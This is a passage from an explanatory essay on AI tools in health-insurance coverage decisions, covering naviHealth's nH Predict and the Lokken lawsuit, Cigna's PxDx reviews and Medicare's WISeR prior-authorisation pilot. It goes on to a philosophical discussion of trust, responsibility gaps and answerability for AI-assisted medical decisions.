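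Prior authorisation also blocks care that patients should get. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* cites a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department on Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits under contract. The inspector general reviewed a sample of refused requests from June 2019 and found that 13 per cent met Medicare's coverage rules.

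Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that defends prior authorisation, argues that the process works, on the grounds that doctors and patients leave 88 per cent of denials unchallenged and most reversals follow a correction to the paperwork. The point about paperwork has some force. The low rate of appeals is weaker evidence, because a patient may not appeal when the denial was right, but also when she is too ill, doesn't know that she can, or has already gone without the care.

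Executives at nearly every major American health insurer have told Wall Street analysts that using AI for coverage decisions would save money, according to KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*. Michelle Mello, who co-wrote a Stanford study of the practice, told KFF Health News that AI trained on the wrongful denials of a bad human system could replicate that system. This is the wrong-label problem again, because past denials would be used as labels for care that patients did not need. Mello's team also found real benefits.

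### A forecast of 16.6 days

The best-known case concerns nH Predict, a tool belonging to naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health-news site STAT reported in *Denied by AI* (2023) that the tool compares details such as a patient's age, diagnosis, other illnesses, living situation and physical function with the records of millions of earlier patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the tool's outputs, which include the expected length of stay in the nursing facility, how much function the patient is likely to regain there, how intensive the therapy should be, the chance of a return to hospital, the help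 the patient will need afterwards, and where similar patients went when they left.

Ross and Herman reported the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin who had shattered her left shoulder and was allergic to pain medicine. The tool estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer stopped paying. She lived alone, and her medical notes recorded that she was in severe pain and could not dress, get to the bathroom or push a walker without help. She spent her savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, to continue her rehabilitation. More than a year later a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of care.

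Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, another naviHealth client. Her case shows what can happen when an insurer follows such a forecast closely, but it is not evidence of how UnitedHealthcare used the tool.

A forecast of 16.6 days could be an accurate average for patients like Walter and still be badly wrong for her, because many of those patients would have stayed longer. The lengths of stay in earlier patients' records may also have depended on when their insurers stopped paying. If insurers end stays on the forecast date and a later version of the tool is trained on those stays, its forecasts could become shorter even though nobody is recovering faster. This is a risk of the design rather than a documented fault of nH Predict.

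### Keeping within 1 per cent

In November 2023 Ross and Herman reported in STAT that naviHealth managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 per cent of the length that the tool projected. The company later tightened this to 1 per cent. Employees who missed the target risked discipline, they reported.

For a forecast of 16.6 days, 3 per cent is about 12 hours and 1 per cent is about 4. Nobody can predict recovery from a broken shoulder that precisely. A target for the average across many patients would be more reasonable, since long and short stays would partly cancel out, but it would still allow little variation. If a coordinator had 20 patients, each with a forecast of 16.6 days, the forecasts would total 332 days. The 3 per cent target would allow about 10 extra days across all 20 patients, and the 1 per cent target about 3. One patient who needed 10 extra days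 would use all of the first allowance and three times the second, unless other patients left early.

UnitedHealth told STAT that the tool was a guide for planning care and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria. Both accounts can be partly true, because a company can forbid staff to deny care based on a forecast and still judge them by how closely patients' stays match it.

In October 2024 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a majority staff report on UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The report found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 per cent of prior-authorisation requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. CEPR, a progressive think tank, points to internal documents in the report containing praise for UnitedHealthcare's "Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization"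 technology, which is separate from nH Predict.

UnitedHealth said the report mischaracterised its practices and ignored Medicare criteria that call for closer scrutiny of this kind of care. The company's own figures show the rise, but not what caused it or how many of the refusals were wrong. The figures cover requests made before admission, whereas the reported 1 per cent target concerned the length of stays that had already begun.

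### UnitedHealth's account

UnitedHealth set out its position most fully in its court filing of February 2026. According to the filing, naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals. About 460 of them handle prior authorisation and 1,500 handle continued stays. Coordinators are allowed to approve care but not to deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether a service is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

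According to the filing, the medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict when they deny care. Coordinators stopped using the tool for any part of prior authorisation in May 2023. They still use its reports during a stay to plan for discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. Such planning would help someone like the woman in the opening case, whose daughter could not come until Thursday.

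They also use the tool to help decide when to review a patient's case, though the filing says the coordinator sets the schedule by her own clinical judgement. On each review date, the coordinator either authorises more days or refers the case to a physician. So even on UnitedHealth's account, the forecast can affect when a patient could face a denial.

The timing matters because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose that each review of a patient who still needs care has a 10 per cent chance of ending it wrongly. Over three weeks, a patient whose case comes up weekly has a 27 per cent chance of a wrongful denial, since 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27. If her case comes up every three days, there are seven reviews and the chance is 52 per cent. The physician could make every one of these decisions without looking at the forecast. (These error rates are invented, and Medicare itself requires periodic assessments,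 so having some reviews is not suspicious.)

### *Estate of Lokken*

UnitedHealth wrote that filing for a Minnesota lawsuit that began in November 2023. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his therapy after less than three weeks and used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care to him and many others.

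The complaint also alleges that patients won more than 90 per cent of their appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealed. On these figures, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals, of which about 18 would succeed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate is weak evidence about the denials that were not appealed. Newspapers were therefore wrong to call it an "error rate", as they often did. The low appeal rate does suggest that a company could make many mistakes before appeals revealed them.

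In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state law on which they depended. He allowed two claims to proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. UnitedHealthcare had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on claims, and the court must still decide whether the company kept that promise. In June 2025 the judge refused to reconsider his ruling and confirmed that the case was limited to the terms of those documents.

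The surviving claims are thus about who made the decisions, not whether the patients needed care. The plaintiffs might win if doctors merely approved the tool's forecasts, even if most of the forecasts were right, but they could lose if doctors decided each case themselves, even if many of the denials were wrong.

The two sides then disputed which evidence UnitedHealth had to hand over. The company agreed to provide nH Predict reports, training materials and data on the notices that tell patients their coverage is ending. By February 2026 it had produced more than 5,500 documents. It objected to requests about the tool's design, government investigations, its internal "AI Review Board", and employees' pay and disciplinary records, arguing that they were irrelevant to a narrow contract dispute. The personnel records could help test STAT's report about the 1 per cent target, since they might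 show whether managers punished staff for missing it.

The parties kept arguing over documents after the court issued a discovery order on 9 March 2026. On 24 March the plaintiffs asked for the bids UnitedHealth submits to Medicare when it prices its plans. They want to show that customers overpaid for insurance that promised decisions by clinicians. In August UnitedHealth asked for permission to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which can stop customers from challenging a price a company has filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed on 17 August, replies that the company knew about the overpayment theory from the start and has raised the defence more than a year too late.

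At that point the parties had not yet submitted expert reports or argued over whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of everyone in their position. No court had decided whether nH Predict took the place of doctors.

The plaintiffs could answer that question fairly directly by comparing the dates on the coverage notices with the forecast dates. A close match alone would not show that the forecast influenced the decisions, because an accurate forecast would also match the date a careful doctor ended the stay. Patients whose notes showed that they were recovering more slowly than forecast would be more revealing. If their coverage still ended on the forecast date, it would be hard to believe that the forecast had no influence.

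### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

A doctor's name on a denial does not show how much thought the doctor gave it. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system the insurer Cigna used to check whether it covered the test or treatment on a claim for the diagnosis listed. The system flagged mismatches, and Cigna's doctors could reject them in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

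Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting technology that matched codes and did not use AI. It said the system sped up payment for common, low-cost services and never stopped anyone from getting care, because the reviews took place after treatment. This answers part of the criticism, since a doctor may not need long to see that a code is missing from a list, and a patient whose claim is denied after a blood test has already had the test. But she may receive the bill, and no doctor could have read her notes in 1.2 seconds to see whether she was an exception.

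### Medicare pays contractors from the savings

Until recently, traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative to Medicare Advantage, seldom asked doctors to get approval in advance. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 kinds of service, including epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, skin substitutes and the knee operation that Moseley had tested. It excludes emergencies and services that Medicare covers only for hospital inpatients. A technology company in each state uses AI to help review the requests. A doctor may skip the request, but the claim is then reviewed before Medicare pays it.

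Medicare already used private companies to check claims. They are insurers with regional contracts, and some of their reviews include clinical records, according to a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress (reproduced in Congress.wiki, 2026). CMS pays these insurers for the cost of that work, but it pays the WISeR companies a percentage of what Medicare saves. Their payment depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim", according to GAO's description of the formula, quoted in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

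Published accounts differ on the percentage. A press release from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, gives a maximum of 20 per cent. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article by opponents of the pilot in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, gives 25 per cent.

CMS attached three main safeguards to the formula.

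| Safeguard | What it does | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician review | A licensed clinician must review every denial | The clinician works for a company that earns money from denials |
| Appeals | The company loses its payment for a denial if the patient wins on appeal | The company keeps the payment if nobody appeals |
| Quality adjustment | Low scores, for example on timeliness and accuracy, reduce the company's pay | The reduction is only 5 to 10 per cent |

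The quality adjustment figure comes from CMS's guide for the contractors, which EFF obtained through its lawsuit. Doctors' experience of the process also counts towards the adjustment, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026).

To see how strong these safeguards are, suppose a procedure costs Medicare $2,000 and the company's share is 20 per cent. The company earns $400 from a denial that stands and nothing from an approval. If patients overturn one denial in ten, it earns an average of $360 per denial. With 1,000 denials that stand, it earns $400,000. The largest quality reduction would cut this to $360,000, and the company could recover the loss with 112 more denials that stand.

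Losing the fee on a successful appeal cannot make a denial less profitable than an approval, because at worst the company earns nothing either way. CMS could change this by charging a penalty, P, for each reversal. If V is the cost of the procedure, s is the company's share and q is the chance that an appeal will succeed, a denial stops being profitable when

P > sV(1 − q)/q.

If a denial had a one-in-ten chance of reversal, the penalty would have to exceed $3,600, or nine times the fee. A penalty that large would also discourage correct denials, so random audits of unappealed cases would be a better way to catch mistakes.

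The example leaves out some reasons for a company to limit denials. A clinician's review costs the company money, while software can approve a request cheaply. CMS can demand corrections or withhold payment, and a company that wants its agreement to continue needs to protect its reputation. But the incentive still clearly favours denial. CMS's own actuary warned that the contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. EFF lists the actuary's estimates of the pilot's effects among the records that CMS released.

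Paying a flat fee for each review would remove the reward for denial but encourage companies to spend as little time as possible on each case. Paying for accuracy would be better still. Independent clinicians could examine a random sample of approvals and denials, and CMS could deduct money for mistakes of either kind. This is close to Holmström and Milgrom's advice to weaken incentives that reward only the part of a job that is easy to count.

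### The first three months

In the pilot's first three months, CMS challenged four of the six companies over how they were running it. EFF's lawsuit made CMS's letters public on 27 October 2026. Hanson reports the letters' contents and how two of the companies replied.

| Company and state | CMS's complaint | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was 3 | Took "full responsibility" and said it had dealt with most of the causes |
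| Zyter, Arizona | Had sent no letters to tell doctors and patients of its decisions | Blamed a rushed start and technical faults that did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Sent blank or incomplete letters, and its pattern of denials raised questions | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal still did not work after an extension to 5 February | None in the released records |

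Most of these complaints are about delay and disorder rather than greed. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Doctors in Ohio still complained of long waits, and one wrote that patients were calling the office in tears because their procedures for pain had been delayed. The formula cannot explain these problems, because a company that approves every request earns nothing from denials.

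The formula is a more plausible explanation for some of the denials. Two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and Virtix refused more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes thousands of these denials as inappropriate. The totals alone don't show that, because CMS chose services it thought doctors overused, and many requests may have lacked a document. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that about six months into the pilot, CMS ordered Virtix to produce a plan for correcting its faults.

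In Texas, the contractor Cohere Health says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports this alongside an estimate, by federal and company officials, that only 62 per cent of requests in the state were approved at the first attempt. These statements can both be true if software approves the straightforward requests and passes the rest to clinicians. No machine then denies anything, but the software still determines which patients face a possible refusal. Clinicians also know that the software did not classify the cases they receive as straightforward, and experiments on automation bias give reason to think that such signals affect people's judgement.

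Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington State, had back pain so severe that he could not walk. His doctor prescribed a steroid injection. Virtix took three weeks to refuse it, and he needed another four to get the decision changed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. His wife said the clinic had told them that Virtix was refusing every request for this treatment, but confirming this would require the company's records.

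He spent seven weeks in pain, but a count of final denials would leave him out because his treatment eventually went ahead. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in the same state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that once took about two weeks to complete. The hospital association that ran the survey has an interest in the result, and the companies were still fixing their systems at the time, but the figures are consistent with the delays described in CMS's own letters.

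### What a fall in treatment would show

As Hanson points out, CMS's letters do not show that patients lost care they needed. Counting treatments before and after the pilot began would not settle the question either, because the count would not measure how much good the care did.

Suppose doctors in one area gave 1,000 injections a year before the pilot and give 850 under it. If nine in ten of the 150 missing injections would have done nothing, the pilot has prevented 135 useless injections and 15 useful ones. If half would have helped, it has prevented 75 useful ones. Medicare saves the same amount in both cases, and the contractor's formula cannot distinguish between them.

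Some of the missing care might also only be delayed, as patients waiting for an answer in the spring might have their injections in the summer. Others might have had treatment early to avoid the new rules. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) describes a 70-year-old woman in Oklahoma who was worried about the pilot and was having a shoulder replacement sooner than she had expected. If many people brought forward treatment on WISeR's list, procedures would rise before January and drop afterwards, which would exaggerate the pilot's effect.

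National changes could also mislead researchers, because CMS has separately cut spending on some of these services. Comparing the pilot states with similar states can remove much of that effect. According to HPPR, CMS told doctors in briefings that it chose the six states partly because such comparisons were feasible.

To find out whether any lost care was useful, researchers would have to ask patients about their pain, how well they can walk, and whether they turned to opioids or surgery instead. CMS could also approve a random share of the requests its contractors were about to refuse, then compare those patients with those whose requests were refused. This would be ethical only for treatments whose value is in real doubt, but CMS says it chose most of the treatments on its list for that reason.

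### Congress and the pilot's future

On 12 May 2026, GAO concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. GAO said the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the companies. It did not decide whether the companies had wrongly denied care. CMS maintains that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay, using standard and evidence-based procedures.

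GAO's conclusion gave opponents 60 days to force votes on repeal, according to *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot* in Becker's Hospital Review. Olsen's *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026) reports that the Senate rejected the attempt on 16 July, voting 46 to 50 along party lines. Some Republicans also opposed the pilot. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved an amendment to bar CMS from spending federal money on WISeR or anything like it. The bill containing the amendment stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running.

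As of November 2026, WISeR was still running. The temporary law expires on 11 December and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, so opponents will soon have other chances to stop WISeR. CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF discussed adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, which were expected to need more urgent decisions from contractors. Some contractors have struggled to answer requests for back-pain injections within three days.

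## What makes someone responsible for a medical decision, and do AI systems have it?

Hospitals, insurers and Medicare all have a person make or approve medical decisions. The ward doctor has to sign the discharge, UnitedHealth says that only physicians deny care, and CMS requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal in its pilot. The assumption behind these rules is that a person can be responsible for a medical decision in a way that software cannot. This is probably true of the software now in use, but the usual argument for it needs some correction and proves less than people often think.

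### Control, knowledge and moral reasons

Many philosophers set two conditions for moral responsibility, which Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, trace to Aristotle. A person must have had control over what they did, or have lost it through their own recklessness. They must also have understood well enough what they were doing and its likely consequences, or have been negligent in not knowing. For example, if the ward doctor never asked about the woman's home, not knowing about the stairs is probably no excuse.

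Responsibility also requires the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A delirious patient who hits a nurse may control his arm and know that he is hitting someone, but the nurse is unlikely to resent him for it, because he could not grasp why he shouldn't. Some philosophers, including John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, treat this capacity as part of control, which is why many lists of the conditions for responsibility have only two.

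Someone who meets these conditions can be responsible in more than one sense. The philosopher David Shoemaker separates three. An act is attributable to a person when it shows something about what they value. A person is answerable for it when others can reasonably ask for their reasons, and accountable when blame or a sanction would be a fitting response. (Hospitals use "accountable" more broadly, to include having to explain oneself.)

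If the doctor signs the discharge to keep his name out of the weekly report, he is responsible in all three senses. His choice shows that he values his standing with managers more than the woman's safety. She can ask him why he did it and fairly resent him for it. If an error in her record misled him, he is still answerable but probably not accountable, and his mistake shows little about what he values.

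### What the doctor has promised

A neighbour who tells the woman she looks well enough to go home owes her little more than honesty. The doctor owes her more because he has undertaken to look after her. Habli and colleagues describe clinicians and healthcare organisations as implicitly promising patients that they will use good judgement, act competently and provide healing.

Edmund Pellegrino, an American physician and philosopher, made this promise the foundation of medical ethics. In his account, a doctor who offers to help a sick person publicly "professes" that they have the necessary skill and will use it for that person's good. Because illness leaves the patient little choice but to rely on the offer, the doctor has a stronger duty to honour it.

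Because of this promise, "we needed the bed" is a poor answer to a woman with a broken hip. She agreed to treatment for her pneumonia, and nobody told her that the hospital would weigh her recovery against its bed-days. But the doctor has made the same promise to fourteen other patients on the ward, and the hospital has made it to people waiting in the emergency department. The promise therefore rules out sending her home unsafely to improve a metric, but it doesn't settle how the hospital should share its beds among patients who need them.

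### Trusting a doctor and relying on a tool

In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley compares two people who depend on someone else. A burglar has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month, and his plan relies on her leaving then again. A man with a chronic illness is in more pain than usual and goes to the doctor who has supported him for 15 years, confident that she will help. Both may be equally sure of what will happen, but it would be odd to say that the burglar trusts the homeowner.

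Philosophers explain the difference between trust and reliance in several ways. Annette Baier thought that trusting someone means relying on their good will towards you, and not only on their habits. Russell Hardin thought that you trust people when you believe they take your interests into account because the interests are yours. He said he would not trust a fully programmed automaton in the usual sense, even one designed to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. Others hold that trusting someone means thinking they ought to do something, whereas relying on them only means predicting that they will.

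Hatherley argues that medical AI fails all of these tests, because it has no motives and cannot owe anyone anything. This would matter more if AI became better than doctors at diagnosing patients and choosing treatments. He argues that doctors would then have a duty to defer to it, and patients would depend on something that can be reliable but not trustworthy.

Mainz (2023) replies in *Medical AI* that not every account of trust has this result. According to Mark Coeckelbergh, an artificial agent is trustworthy if people believe it will do what it is supposed to do. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes another such account, by Philip Nickel, in which trusting an AI means giving it discretion to answer medically important questions. A hospital could trust its software in either sense. But a broader definition of trust doesn't help a patient who wants a doctor to care about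 her.

Mainz's better reply is that it doesn't matter much whether AI is trustworthy in Hatherley's sense. He compares the complaint to criticising a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. Patients mainly need medical AI to be accurate and consistent, because even a kind doctor does more harm by missing a cancer than a program does by finding it without caring about the patient.

This seems right about accuracy, but software can be reliable at the wrong thing. The algorithm that selected patients for care-management programmes predicted their costs very reliably. Good will is useful because it covers what nobody thought to specify. A doctor who wants the woman to be safe asks about her stairs even though no form requires it. With a tool, somebody has to check whether its objective fits the patient's welfare. She can seldom do this herself, so she needs to trust the people who chose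 and tested the software, even if she doesn't need to trust the software itself.

Mainz also denies that trust creates moral obligations on its own. In his example, a doctor tells a patient, a fellow Jehovah's Witness, that he will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter. The patient refuses the transfusion, trusts the doctor not to tell his wife that it was possible, and dies. The law may require the doctor to keep silent, but Mainz thinks it implausible that the doctor has a moral duty to do so.

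Many doctors would disagree with him about this case. His general point is still plausible, and it fits Pellegrino's view that the obligation comes from the doctor's promise. If the man in chronic pain stopped trusting his doctor, she would still owe him the same careful treatment.

### The argument against responsible software

Together, these ideas support an argument that no AI system is responsible for a medical decision:

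1. To be responsible for a medical decision, one must control it, know what one is doing, and be able to recognise and act on moral reasons.
2. An AI system gives weight only to what its objective contains, so it cannot recognise any other moral reason.
3. A responsible person must also be able to explain the decision, regret it, apologise for it and suffer a sanction. An AI system cannot.
4. A clinician's responsibility rests partly on good will and a promise to the patient. An AI system has no good will and cannot make a promise.
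5. Therefore, no AI system is responsible for a medical decision.

Few philosophers would deny that blame requires the capacities in the first premise. But some think people can owe an explanation for harm they could not have prevented, so the premise is easier to defend for blame than for answerability.

The claim about objectives fits the discharge tool well, because the stairs are not among its inputs and so can't count against sending the woman home. The claim fits a language model less well, because developers use a score to train the model, but the trained model does not have to use that score when it answers. It may mention the stairs and the absent daughter because it learned from text in which people worry about such things. People disagree about whether it then recognises a reason or only produces the words of someone who would.

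Clinicians follow metrics too, as the Bristol eye clinics did when they delayed follow-up appointments to meet a target. But the people who ran the clinics could see what the target left out, so it makes sense to ask them about it and perhaps to blame them. The discharge tool lacks that ability, so it cannot have failed to use it. The premise is therefore stronger as a claim about what clinicians can do than about how they usually behave.

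The ability to explain a decision once clearly separated doctors from AI systems. *The Physician's Conundrum*, a 2021 column in Justia Verdict, compared a diagnostic system with a colleague. A doctor who consults a colleague can ask for her reasoning and challenge her assumptions, but could not do this with the systems of the time. Language models can now give reasons and respond to objections. Those reasons may not describe what produced the answer, though people also invent reasons after the fact.

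Answering for a decision takes more than a fluent explanation. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* contrasts a person who answers for an act with an eyewitness who gives a detached report. Someone who answers describes what they were trying to do and why it seemed good to them, assures the injured person that they took care, and may apologise. The answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed". A model can produce the same sentence, but it means little unless someone vouches for it.

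It is harder to argue that AI systems can't be responsible because they can't feel regret or punishment, since companies feel nothing either and people still hold them responsible. Practice Fusion felt no remorse about the opioid alert, yet it made sense for prosecutors to demand an admission and a large payment. The company had money to lose, and it employed people who could understand the complaint, change its policy and apologise on its behalf. Some philosophers think a company's responsibility is just the responsibility of those people.

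So a sanction seems to make sense even for something that cannot feel, as long as it can lose something of its own and decide to behave differently as a result. The discharge tool owns nothing. A legislature could require a compensation fund for each tool, but the owner would pay for it, and switching off the tool would also punish the owner.

Blame is partly a way to deter mistakes. Software may not need punishment for that purpose, because retraining can remove a fault more dependably than fear changes a doctor. But people have to decide to make the correction, and they can neglect to do so. Epic's second sepsis model was much better than its first, but many organisations went on using the first for years afterwards.

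Someone also has to recognise an error before it can be corrected. In the intensive-care example, retraining the survival model on recent deaths made its harmful forecasts look perfect. Even a complete correction helps only future patients. The woman with the broken hip is still owed an explanation, and perhaps an apology and compensation.

The premise about good will and promises is strong for a discharge score or a sepsis alert, since nobody seriously thinks these programs care about anyone. It is less certain for the most advanced systems, because people disagree about whether any of them understands or cares. Mainz accepts that it would probably be reasonable to ask whether we can trust a highly developed conscious AI. Even a system that cared would have trouble keeping a promise to a patient if its developer could change or withdraw the system overnight.

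The repaired argument therefore works for narrow tools such as the discharge score. It gives good reason to doubt that today's language models are responsible for what happens to patients, but it does not rule out that a future AI system could be.

### When nobody is in control

If the software is not responsible, the people who made or used it may be, though Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that for some machines they are not.

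His argument starts with ordinary machines. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because he knew how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The instructions for a device, whether written or just common knowledge, determine who is responsible. Users learn from them what the device will do, and so control of it passes from the maker to the user.

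This boundary does not hold for a machine that learns. Matthias describes a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building set the lift to do that, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. A lift that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors, even if its average performance keeps improving.

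Programmers used to write every instruction, so they could find and fix mistakes. With a neural network, they can only test how it behaves, because what it has learned is spread over many numerical weights. If the network keeps learning in use, those tests also go out of date. A responsibility gap arises when the machine causes harm and nobody had enough control over it to be blamed justly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the argument as follows: the less people can control a technology or intervene in what it does, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

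One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung-cancer cells in biopsy images in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this led to more false alarms, which can cause great distress and expense. Matthias thinks that the programmer has done the best anyone could and is not responsible for a particular false alarm, provided the machine's limitations are known in advance. He rejects the obvious solution of having an expert check each result, because the program is meant for places without experts and would be unnecessary if every machine could have one.

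People still bear a good deal of responsibility in this example. Suppose the program reads 10,000 biopsies, 100 of them with cancer, and wrongly reports cancer in 10 per cent of the others. The designers can predict that there will be about 990 false alarms, though nobody can predict which healthy patients will get them. The designers chose that rate and can answer for it, and for whether they told the clinics about it. The clinics can answer for whether they arranged a second test.

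Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind because they do not guarantee that a particular case will go right. That seems too strict for medicine, where doctors routinely take responsibility for treatments they know will harm a small share of patients. His argument is most convincing when even the error rate is unknown, as it would be for a tool that keeps changing after testing. Many clinical tools stay fixed after training, so a hospital can at least test the version it will use.

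Hospitals also differ from his remote clinics because they often have both the machine and the expert. An expert's presence does not establish how much the expert can control.

### A sepsis recommendation at the bedside

Habli and colleagues examined this question using the AI Clinician, the system that learned fluid and vasopressor doses from old intensive-care records. It had not yet been used to advise doctors, so they considered a hypothetical case in which it was. A doctor would make the final decision about each dose, and they accept that she would meet the usual conditions of responsibility for that choice. But they argue that this account is incomplete, because the software would interpret the data, which is an important part of the decision.

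Her control would be weaker because the software might not optimise for what she intends. Patients lose fluid through sweat and breath, which no device records, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much. A doctor might ignore a bizarre blood result because someone probably mishandled the sample, but the software treats it as real. The AI Clinician also considers only the patient's current state, so it could recommend a sudden change in the dose of a drug that doctors would usually adjust gradually.

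Her knowledge would also be weaker, because she could not see how the system reached its recommendation. She could not easily compare the recommendation with best practice either, because doctors disagree about how to treat sepsis and the advice keeps changing.

Habli and colleagues see a dilemma in calling such a system merely advisory. The system adds little if the doctor takes the time to form her own view of each dose, but she has even less control and knowledge if she accepts its advice blindly. They conclude that nobody involved robustly meets the traditional conditions of responsibility for what the system recommends.

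The dilemma is real but probably overstated, because a doctor can vary her approach from dose to dose. She can refuse fluid at a glance for the patient who already has too much, look carefully at a recommendation that surprises her, and quickly accept an ordinary one. She would then have a good deal of control over obvious errors but hardly any over subtle ones.

Habli and colleagues recommend counting developers and safety engineers among the people who may be responsible for harm. In other industries, developers write a safety case, a document that sets out the evidence and reasoning that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Habli and colleagues think a safety case for clinical AI has to keep changing as hospitals learn how staff and patients respond to the system. If the system kept recommending more fluid for patients who already had too much, someone would have the job of finding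 out and could not claim to be unaware of the problem after the first few reports, although this would not restore anyone's control over individual recommendations.

### Too few responsible people, or too many

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts the responses to this problem into three groups. Some people doubt that responsibility gaps exist, some accept that they exist but see little reason for concern, and some think they are a serious problem. Tigard (2020) denies that they exist in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*.

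A good argument against responsibility gaps is that many apparent ones disappear once somebody investigates. The care-management algorithm passed over sick Black patients, although nobody wrote a rule telling it to. People chose cost as its label, others bought the algorithm, and neither group had compared its scores with patients' health. An investigator could examine these ordinary human decisions, however complicated the software was.

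This does not cover every case, because sometimes harm happens even though everyone has been careful. It may then be reasonable to treat the harm like a rare reaction to a well-tested drug, for which nobody is to blame. Matthias himself describes an engineer on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm because the radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible for the loss, and society pays for it.

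Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that much of this dispute repeats an older philosophical one about the importance of reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. If being responsible means being an appropriate target of resentment, a careful doctor is not responsible for an accident, and there is a responsibility gap. If responsibility also includes a duty to answer to the person who was hurt, the gap is much smaller.

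Kiener takes the second view further than most and argues that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver is not to blame, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. If they ask him what happened, he owes them an answer.

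In his view, someone is answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this strict moral answerability. It differs from strict liability in law because a person who shows that they took proper care faces no further consequences.

He supports it with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. If a father does not take his children to the beach today, he has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver had a reason to keep pedestrians safe, and now that he cannot, the next best thing he can do for the family is to answer to them.

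On this account, many people would be answerable for the woman's broken hip. The doctor signed the form, the developers left out her home circumstances, and the managers chose bed-days as the measure of success. Each contributed, and each had a duty to guard against unsafe discharges. Adding more people does not reduce what each owes her, because answerability is not a fixed quantity that they divide between them. But a colleague who would have signed the form if the doctor had refused is not answerable, because he did not contribute to the injury.

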